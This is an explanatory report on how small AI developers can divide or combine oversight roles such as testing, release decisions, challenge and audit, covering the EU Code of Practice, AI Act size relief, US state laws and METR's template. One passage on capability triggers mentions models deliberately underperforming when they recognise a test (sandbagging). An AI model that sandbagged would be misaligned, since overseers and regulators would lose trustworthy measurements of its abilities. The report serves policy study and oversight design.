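# Safety governance in small AI developers: which oversight roles can be combined and which need independence

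## Small AI developers, oversight functions and the comparison with workplace safety

Safety governance in an organisation that develops AI is the division of work and authority for controlling a model's risks. It covers who looks for dangers in a model, who decides on its release, who may object, and who checks afterwards that the agreed work was done. Each of these tasks is an oversight function. Large developers can give them to separate teams. A small developer is one that trains, fine-tunes or builds on AI models with too few staff to give each function its own person. It has to combine functions, so the same engineer may test a model and approve its release.

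Role consolidation means that one person holds several oversight functions, or holds an oversight function together with a product job. This often does not reduce safety. For example, the person who ran the tests is usually the best person to write them up. Consolidation becomes a problem when it leads to self-review, where people judge their own work or decisions. A check on someone else's work is worth more when the checker is independent, meaning that the checker's pay, career and workload do not depend on the person or decision under review. No study has tested which functions one person can safely combine at an AI developer. The closest large body of evidence covers how small firms in other industries manage worker safety.

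### Three kinds of small developer

Small developers do different work depending on whether they build models or AI systems. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, compares the model to an engine and the AI system to the car that people drive.

A developer that trains general models gathers the data, runs the training and produces a model that can do many unrelated tasks. Because the model is new, no outsider can tell the developer what it can do.

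A fine-tuner starts with an open-weight model, one whose maker has released its trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download, and trains it further for some purpose, such as answering medical questions or writing in Icelandic. This extra training costs far less than the original run, but it can change behaviour that the maker tested, including the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The maker's test results then no longer describe the fine-tuner's model.

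An application builder connects someone else's model to instructions, documents, software tools and a user interface, without training any model itself. It usually cannot inspect the model, and most of the risk it adds comes from the use it chooses. In a recruitment example from CMS's lawyers, a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant to polish the wording of CVs remains an ordinary user. But if the company builds an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, it may become the legal provider of a high-risk AI system and take on a provider's duties.

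An AI developer can be "small" in headcount, revenue or training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can be small by one measure and large by another, and even one that is small by all three could do serious harm. Some hypothetical cases show this. Twelve researchers with no revenue but a rich backer could rent enough chips to train a general model, using a great deal of compute. A payroll-software company with four hundred staff might add a chatbot to its product and use no training compute at all. Two people who fine-tune an open-weight model on virology papers and give the result away would be small by all three measures, but could do more harm than either of the others if their model helped someone make a pathogen. A recruitment agent can also be built without training a model, yet a fault in it could turn away thousands of suitable applicants.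 Headcount determines how many people are available to check one another's work, but it is a poor guide to how much checking is needed.

### The size classes of the European Union

European Union law classifies firms by staff numbers and finances. The European Commission's *SME definition* gives the ceilings for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and its *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) adds a class for firms that have outgrown the SME ceilings.

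| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A firm must stay within the staff ceiling and at least one of the two financial ceilings. A stand-alone AI developer with nine employees, €1 million in sales and €300 million of investors' money in the bank is therefore a micro-enterprise. Its balance sheet is far above every ceiling in the table, but its turnover is below €2 million. A firm in a larger group may have to add the group's staff and accounts to its own, so a ten-person laboratory owned by a large technology company would not count as small. The classes do not take training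 compute or potential harm into account.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both definitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in July 2026. In November 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that would widen the small mid-cap class for other laws. The new limits would be fewer than 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), or alternatively €172 million in total assets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026). The Council, where the member states' governments sit, still has to adopt the rules formally. The draft from the Council of the EU (2026) does not list the AI Act among the regulations to be amended, so the Act's ceiling stays at 750 employees.

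About 94% of EU companies are at the bottom of this scale. EUbusiness counts 25.85 million companies in the EU, of which 24.2 million are micro-enterprises. Only 43,420 are larger than medium-sized, and some 38,000 of those are small mid-caps. The count covers all industries, with no separate figure for AI developers.

A firm's legal size class is only a rough guide to whether it is a small developer in practice. A software company of 200 people is medium-sized in law but may have only three people working on the safety of its models, too few to give each of the nine functions to a different person.

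### Nine oversight functions

The work of controlling a model's risks divides into nine functions. The examples in the table come from one imaginary six-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer pharmacists' questions about drug interactions.

| Oversight function | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the release decision | Deciding whether a model goes out, and answering for the result | The chief executive decides whether the new version goes live on Monday |
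| Identifying and testing for hazards | Working out what could go wrong and measuring how often it does | An engineer asks the model about 500 dangerous drug pairs and records every miss |
| Building safeguards | Making the model or system safer | A programmer adds a filter that withholds any dose missing from a reference table |
| Security | Keeping weights, data and accounts away from intruders | Someone controls who can copy the fine-tuned weights |
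| Monitoring and incident response | Watching the model in use and acting when it fails | Someone reads flagged answers every day and can switch the service off |
| Documentation and contact with regulators | Recording what the model is and how the company tested it, and dealing with authorities | Someone writes the technical file and answers an authority's letter |
| Challenge | Arguing with a plan or decision while it can still change | A colleague asks why nobody tested doses for children |
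| Audit | Checking afterwards whether the other functions did their work | An outside reviewer compares the test log with the claims in the technical file |
| A channel for staff concerns | Giving employees a safe way to report a problem past their own manager | An employee who thinks the tests stopped too early can write to a board member |

Most of these have a close counterpart in the published frameworks. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks and other documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. The groups include model and infrastructure security, post-deployment monitoring, system documentation and the protection of whistleblowers. But challenge has no group of its own. The nearest groups are board oversight and protections against conflicts of interest, and both depend on a board or a management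 layer that a company of six may not have.

That scheme puts testing and audit in a single group. This is reasonable for a catalogue of measures but less helpful for assigning people, because the tester examines what the model does, while the auditor's work includes checking that the tester did the job. Saeri and colleagues also found that the frameworks use some common terms for different activities done by different people. For example, they note that there is little consensus on who should do "red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. A small developer that reads "carry out red teaming" in a framework may therefore not learn whether it can use its own engineer.

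Challenge and audit happen at different times and examine different things, though they are also easy to confuse because both involve questioning other people's work. The pharmacist company's challenger speaks up before Monday's release and wants to change it. Its auditor comes in later, has no stake in that release, and examines the whole arrangement, including whether anybody challenged anything.

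### The three lines

The best-known scheme for separating such functions is the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives the first expertise and support, and also monitors and challenges how it handles risk. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the governing body, usually the board, rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the model to AI companies and placed research leads, product managers and the executives above them in the first line. Of the nine functions, the release decision, testing, safeguards, security and monitoring belong mostly to the first line, challenge to the second and audit to the third. Documentation and contact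 with regulators can sit in the first or the second. A channel for staff concerns bypasses all three lines and should lead to the board. The IIA issued a new version of the model on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), but the risk-software company Protecht found it not materially different from the 2020 version (*The Three Lines in 2026*, 2026).

It is doubtful that the model fits small developers well. The IIA presented the 2020 version as suitable for all organisations, "regardless of size or complexity" (IIA Netherlands, *Important update Three Lines Model*), but Schuett had larger companies in mind, from medium-sized research laboratories to big technology firms. In a company of six, one full-time auditor would be a sixth of the workforce. Conference slides from GLC Europe, which are weak evidence, describe "dual-hatting" as common in small and mid-sized organisations, meaning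 that the same people do first-line and second-line work or that risk and audit duties overlap.

It is also unclear how much a firm loses by departing from the model. Schuett found that it was widely adopted, with 75% of the internal auditors in one international survey saying that their organisation followed it, but found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but this finding concerns perceptions in very large firms. One of the standard criticisms Schuett collected applies with some force to small teams, which is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. The three lines are a useful vocabulary for saying who checks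 whom, but they have not been shown to be the minimum a firm needs.

### Why workplace safety is the comparison

Occupational health and safety (OHS) is the law and practice of preventing injury and illness at work. Its duties apply to nearly every employer, from two-person roofing businesses to refineries, so small firms have long had to meet obligations that large firms give to specialist departments. Researchers have spent decades studying how small firms cope. In *Intermediary Perspectives on Total Worker Health in Small Businesses*, Cunningham, Jacklitsch and Richards (2021) report that 90% of firms in the United States have fewer than 20 employees, and that small firms tend to have fewer resources for safety, carry out fewer safety activities and bear a heavier burden of injury and illness. Size is among the best predictors of how much a firm does for safety. Small AI developers face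 a similar problem, and OHS offers a comparison for which injury data exist.

The comparison is limited because workplace hazards mostly threaten a firm's own staff and are often familiar, while an AI model can harm large numbers of people outside the firm in ways that nobody has catalogued. Research on workshops and building sites therefore provides only indirect evidence about AI developers.

In occupational health and safety (OHS), a risk assessment is the employer's examination of what in the work could hurt someone, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and what to do about it. In a joinery with eight workers, it might cover the saw blade, the noise and the wood dust, and lead to a guard, ear defenders and an extractor fan. The assessment protects workers only if these measures are in use, and a firm that has the document without them has only paper compliance. For an AI developer,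 the counterpart is identifying and testing for hazards, together with the safeguards that follow.

The competent person is someone with enough training and knowledge to manage a firm's safety duties. This can be the owner, an employee with other work, or an outside consultant, but the employer remains legally responsible in every case. OHS thus allows considerable role consolidation from the start, with competence considered before independence. There is some practical support for making a named person responsible for safety in a small firm. Cunningham and colleagues followed health departments, safety consultants and other outside bodies that had offered help to 50 small businesses. In a closing discussion with 11 participants, they heard that choosing one or two employees as responsible contacts had helped the programmes succeed. This is the opinion of a few advisers, and the researchers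 did not compare injury rates.

A worker safety representative is an employee who speaks for colleagues on safety, usually elected by them or appointed by a union. The role combines raising staff concerns with some opportunity to challenge the employer, since representatives have a right to be heard before certain decisions. They are paid by the employer they may have to criticise, so they are not independent in the way an outside auditor is. For that reason, the law in many countries forbids employers to penalise them for doing the job.

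## What safety frameworks and laws require of developers of different sizes

Unlike occupational safety law, the most detailed AI safety rules apply to only a few developers, determined mainly by their compute use, revenue or model capabilities. In the European Union, a small firm covered by these rules gets simpler paperwork and a shorter management structure but keeps most of the duties.

### Who holds which responsibility under the EU Code

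The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this category. The Act is vague about how to meet the duties, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Companies that do not sign it must comply with the Act another way.

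According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only its Safety and Security chapter. The Commission considers that chapter relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. Many signatories probably need only the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright.

The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, contains ten commitments. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and provides a lighter arrangement for SMEs and small mid-caps.

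| Responsibility | Standard arrangement | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | One member of the supervisory board may take the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers under them | The same |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | At least one executive with this task |
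| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit function and, where appropriate, outside assurance | The supervisory board periodically assesses the firm's processes |

This is the three lines model with a board above it. A company that follows this arrangement can presume it has met this part of the commitment, but it may choose a different structure that suits it better.

The Code's relief for smaller firms on support and monitoring is ambiguous. In a large company, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research or products. The Code requires smaller firms to have one executive who monitors risk, but it does not repeat this ban. If the ban still applied, the provision for smaller firms would be redundant, because the general rule already requires at least one such executive. The Code therefore probably allows a small developer's head of product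 to monitor the product's risks too, which is the most doubtful kind of role consolidation. A regulator could still insist on separation, because signatories have agreed to interpret every measure in light of the Code's purpose of controlling systemic risk.

The Code's relief on assurance is clearer. A small firm can do without an internal auditor if its supervisory board approves a regular assessment of whether the firm's safety framework is adequate and whether the firm has followed it. But the Code does not prohibit the executives who did the work from writing that assessment, so the board could be approving their review of themselves. And in a start-up whose founders are its only directors, nobody on the board is independent of management.

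Commitment 8 also requires enough staff, money, information and compute for the people who hold these responsibilities, and a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include open challenge to decisions, sufficient independence for the staff who assess risks, no retaliation against people who report a risk to the authorities, and an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. In a company of six people, such a survey would offer little anonymity.

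### What the Code requires of outside evaluators

The Code defines an "independent external" person or organisation as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. That person or organisation must also reach conclusions free from the developer's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The definition does not specify whether an ordinary fee counts as financial dependence. It probably does not if the developer is one of many clients, because the Code calls for developers to appoint evaluators and give them resources. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would be much harder to call independent.

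Under Appendix 3, both outside evaluators and the developer's own team test the model for each systemic risk. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and sound information security. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them adequate time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's responses without the evaluators' permission.

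A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A small firm can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, for help with these requirements, but the Office is not obliged to provide it.

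After release, developers must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and they generally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

Every provider must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The internal team, too, needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk it is assessing, as shown for instance by a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Few companies of ten people will employ a specialist in each risk.

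### How many people this takes

The Code sets no minimum headcount, but it implies one if nobody is to review their own work. The count below is inferred from the text and does not appear in any published source. It assumes that a committee has at least two members and that one tester is enough. It excludes managers below the executives because they add a layer of management but no reviewer.

| Task | Standard arrangement | Smaller firm |
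|---|---|---|
| Oversight by the board | 2 | 1 |
| Executive who owns the risk | 1 | 1 |
| Tester | 1 | 1 |
| Executive who supports and monitors | 1 | 1 |
| Internal assurance | 1 | 0 (the board member does it) |
| Outside evaluator | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** |

The tester has a separate row because the Code also has the monitoring executive conduct risk assessments, which means the executive reviews their own work. The Code allows this, which reduces the number of people a small firm needs to four. If that executive may also run the product, the number falls to three: a director, an executive and an outside evaluator. Where one of the exceptions removes the evaluator, only the director and the executive remain, although a regulator could object that one executive is not the "adequate staffing" that the Code requires for testing.

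The safety chapter does not apply to the six-person company that fine-tunes a model for pharmacists. If it did, the five-person version would take up half its staff, and the company would also need a director from outside management and an independent evaluator.

### Other relief in the Code, and its authors' assumption about numbers

A recital (an introductory statement of principle) in the Code allows simplified compliance for SMEs and small mid-caps where this is proportionate, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. The binding text is narrower. It lets smaller firms put less detail into the report that every provider sends to the AI Office before release, but only as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. It does not exempt them from testing, safeguards or incident reporting.

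A developer may gain more from the rules that depend on a model's capability. To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception, it compares its model with a reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared or has completed the full risk assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and the developer must foresee no materially different way it could cause harm. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which is easy for a company comparing two of its own models but difficult for a newcomer that has only another company's published weights. A separate rule exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than one the public can already download.

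The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In an accompanying statement, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let providers contest their classification quickly, or add criteria based on capability. If the Commission does none of this, small developers could fall under a structure designed with the largest laboratories in mind.

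### Size relief in the EU AI Act

Far more small developers are likely to be covered by the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as the recruitment agent that ranks candidates. These rules depend on what a system is for, and small developers are not exempt. They will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering matters such as design, testing, incident reporting and staff responsibilities.

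The amendments of July 2026, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ease the burden in several ways:

- **Article 17** makes the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, with SMEs and small mid-caps particularly in view. The provider must still be rigorous enough to make its system comply with the Act.
- **Article 63** lets SMEs meet some parts of the quality management system in a simplified way, which previously only micro-enterprises could do. The Commission has to issue guidelines on which parts. The relief excludes small mid-caps and any SME with partner or linked enterprises, so a large group cannot obtain it by putting a risky product into a small subsidiary.
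- **Article 11** allows SMEs and small mid-caps to use a simplified form for technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept.

Article 62 is unchanged. It gives SMEs priority access to national regulatory sandboxes, where a company can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision. It also provides for training, advice, and assessment fees that take account of a firm's size. It does not cover small mid-caps, but the Omnibus gives them priority in a new sandbox that the AI Office may set up.

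Penalties also depend on size. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the Act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, and now for small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two. A micro-enterprise with €1 million in annual turnover would therefore face a maximum fine of €30,000, regardless of how much investor funding it held. That may be too little to persuade a well-funded start-up to hire an extra tester.

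ACT, a trade association for technology companies, had told policymakers that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small firms. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), it welcomed the Omnibus for addressing several of its concerns but noted that gaps remain. The changes reduce paperwork but make little difference to which roles a company can combine, because Article 17 never required companies to assign the responsibilities they document to different people.

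### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own. California's SB 53 came first, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they report. New York later rewrote its RAISE Act along similar lines, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed its law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, except that Illinois adds an audit requirement.

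The laws classify developers by training compute and revenue, not headcount. A company that trains a model above a compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and one that also has revenue above a second threshold is a "large frontier developer". Only a few companies may currently meet these thresholds, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

California's law gives the large frontier developers the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance, publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and give staff an anonymous channel for concerns. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has a shorter list:

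- publishing basic information about each new frontier model when it releases the model
- reporting critical safety incidents to the state
- making no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- refraining from retaliation against employees who report serious dangers

One person could carry out everything on that list, including the tests behind the published information, without breaking the law.

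Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction does this. The requirement applies to the companies that can most easily pay for an auditor and are most likely to have separate internal teams already. A frontier developer with twelve staff and little revenue has fewer people to check one another's work, but is not required to have an outside audit.

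### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a voluntary policy template for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced. The main idea of the template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is that a developer should start with cheap tests and take on expensive duties only if the results show they are needed.

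The light regime, called Pre-Frontier Measures, applies as long as a model meets three conditions. It must score below a chosen threshold on every benchmark in a general set covering areas such as mathematics and programming. It must also score below separate thresholds on benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research. Finally, its developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. The last condition matters for small developers that fine-tune models, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be dangerous in one field.

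Suppose a company sets its threshold at 20% on BioLP-Bench, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. That is well below the 38.4% that METR gives as the score of an average human expert. If the next version scores 22%, the light regime ends at once, even if every other score is low. The person or team responsible for the tests tells the chief executive, the outside auditor and the rest of the company that Frontier Measures now apply. The company should be expecting this, since it has been forecasting how much more training would take it past each threshold.

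Frontier Measures involve more people. At least every six months, the company tests what its model could do for someone who made a serious effort to misuse it. An internal committee and an outside organisation jointly decide which dangerous abilities they can rule out. Before scaling up its leading model, the company must argue in writing that this is safe and get a third party to approve the argument. If it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt further frontier development until it can.

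The template gives a named individual in the company primary responsibility for making sure that the tests take place, that they are a serious attempt to find out what the model can do, and that safeguards keep pace with its capabilities. This person can also be the engineer who trained the model. Under the light regime, the company consults an outside auditor about its scores and forecasts every three to six months. Under Frontier Measures, it also pays an external organisation to audit its compliance every year. Both regimes thus let a company combine many internal roles and rely on outside review for independence. A small company can staff this more easily than the EU Code's internal structure, provided that it can find and afford a reviewer.

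The template's reference scores are obsolete. They come from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o, which scored 76.6% on the MATH benchmark, and the open-weight models of late 2026 score far higher. A company that set its thresholds below the 2024 scores and then built on a current open-weight model would exceed those thresholds immediately.

Thresholds tied to human expertise, such as the 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, are a better basis for a small developer's policy than scores updated to match whichever model currently leads. Such thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances. In 2024, a model well behind the frontier could reasonably be considered safe from catastrophic misuse, because the frontier models themselves were probably not very dangerous. If the best models can now give an attacker real help, a model one year behind them might do so as well.

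### Firm size, compute and capability as triggers

The three triggers give very different results for the same developers.

| Developer | Firm size | Training compute | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve researchers with a rich backer train a large general model | Lighter duties | Full duties above the threshold | Full duties if the scores are high |
| Two people fine-tune an open-weight model on virology papers | Lighter duties | Probably missed, because fine-tuning uses little compute | Full duties if the tests cover virology |
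| A payroll company with 400 staff adds a chatbot made by someone else | Some relief as a small mid-cap | Missed, because the company trains nothing | Depends on whether the rule covers builders as well as model makers |

Firm size is the easiest of the three to check, but it is a better measure of how much administration a company can handle than of how much harm its model could do.

A compute threshold has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. It covers small teams if they spend enough, and a well-funded start-up could afford to. As a rough calculation, a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed needs about 7 million hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $14 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.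 As chips improve, training at this scale becomes cheaper and the threshold covers more companies. It still doesn't cover the virology model, whose danger comes from its data.

Measured capability is the trigger most closely tied to the harm that the rules are meant to prevent, but it depends most on honest and skilled testing. Too little effort in testing produces a low score, which exempts the company from the expensive duties. Some models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test (sandbagging), which the EU Code requires developers to guard against. If one person in a small company trains the model, runs the tests and would have to do the extra work after a high score, that person has a strong incentive to stop testing early. Under a capability trigger, someone independent therefore needs to check at least the tests that decide which regime applies. METR's regular consultation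 with an outside auditor partly meets this need, but in the light regime the auditor receives the company's own scores.

Regulators can also combine triggers. The EU Code uses compute to decide which developers it covers, developer size to simplify the structure, and capability to grant exceptions.

### The dispute over exempting small firms

The main argument for exemptions is that some rules require the same amount of work whatever the size of the firm. If one tester spends the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests for an evaluation, a company of six loses a sixth of its working time for a month, while a company of a thousand loses 0.1%. The recitals of the Omnibus give a related reason for extending relief to small mid-caps, which otherwise face the rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrow the SME class. Regulators also have limited capacity. The chairs of the Code's safety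 chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff when they expected it to supervise at most 15 providers, and a unit of that size could not give hundreds of companies the same attention.

The case against exempting small developers is that harm from a model is just as serious when a small company built it. Small firms are also less likely to have a second person who might catch a mistake, so exempting them removes outside checks where internal checks are weakest.

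In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he argued that the cutoff was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and that the cost to smaller developers could give richer laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

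Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. These critics and Sacks could both be right, since a law can cover too many companies and still do too little about the dangerous ones.

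The draft also relies on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. This test is looser than the EU Code's ban on financial dependence, because an evaluator with a fixed fee may still hope that the same client will rehire it.

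Sacks has a point about the threshold, and the EU's experts gave a similar warning about the same figure. If it covered hundreds of ordinary companies, regulators would have less attention to give each one. His argument supports moving the threshold, but it does not show that firms are safe because they are small. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would answer his complaint about start-ups, but it would also exempt the twelve researchers with the rich backer, however capable their model. It would be safer to reduce the paperwork for small firms but still require testing, with an outside check on the results. The EU has mostly done this, except that its Code appears to let a small developer's head of product monitor the product's risks.

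## What staff and resources small AI developers have

Under the EU Code, a small firm needs about five people, including a director and an outside evaluator, so that no one reviews their own work. Few small developers publish how many people they have for this, so the evidence is indirect and comes from published safety policies, surveys of companies that mostly use AI, a few staffing disclosures, and estimates of how long compliance work takes.

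### Governance in published safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers work at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100% if its commitment is exemplary. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

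One of the four groups of criteria covers governance, including who owns risks, who challenges decisions and who audits. The median governance score was 20%. The table also gives scores for two of the governance criteria.

| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% |
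| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 0% |

Size alone does not explain the scores. The two lowest belong to Magic, a start-up that trains models to write code, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, both far smaller than Google and Meta. But Google DeepMind scored only two points more than Magic, and Meta only five more, although either could easily afford a risk officer and an audit team. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scored more than twice as much as Meta. Size may still have some effect, since the two small companies come last, but two companies are too few to tell.

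Most of the large companies also lack the roles that a small developer would find hardest to fill. Eight of the twelve scored 0% for an executive risk officer, and seven, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, scored 0% for internal audit. The frameworks are much more specific about how a company will decide whether to develop or release a model than about who will check that decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their decision procedures.

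When a company does put someone in charge of risk, it can be unclear how independent that person is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions and also oversees how the company carries out its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs to the first line or the second. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. If this means owning the risk, the arrangement matches the EU Code, which gives ownership to the executives who run research. If it means monitoring the risk, the arrangement combines roles that the Code requires large companies to keep separate.

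G42 scored highly partly because it has a four-person risk committee: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. A committee of that size would be two-thirds of the staff at a six-person company. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, so its researchers were partly grading their own organisation's work. The score may still show that outside help can improve a framework, at least on paper.

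All these scores measure published commitments. A company may have good checks that it never describes, or may break its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

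The comparison probably makes small developers look better than they are, because it includes only companies that published a framework. Six others also promised in Seoul to publish one but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Most of them are far smaller than Google or Microsoft.

The large American companies have a clearer lead in a broader assessment. A panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence that included policies, research papers, news reports and survey answers. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. However, large companies publish more, which may raise their grades. This is partly why SaferAI's researchers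 looked only at frameworks. Some wealthy companies also received low grades, including xAI with an F and Alibaba Cloud with a D-.

### Safety staff at open-weight developers

Headcounts would be better evidence than policies, but they are scarce. They matter most for developers whose open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, because a developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded.

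In the survey for its index, the Future of Life Institute asked the nine companies how many full-time technical staff they had in teams that work mainly on safety research. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. Of the five companies that did, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" at its Safety Center.

Z.ai has hundreds of employees, too many to count as a small developer, but its safety team may be no larger than a small developer's entire staff. The team works on immediate product safety, including preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and building classifiers that catch harmful content. This work falls mostly under one of the nine oversight functions, building safeguards. In its answer, Z.ai did not describe a team for challenge or audit, and the institute's reviewers found no clear governance structure at the company.

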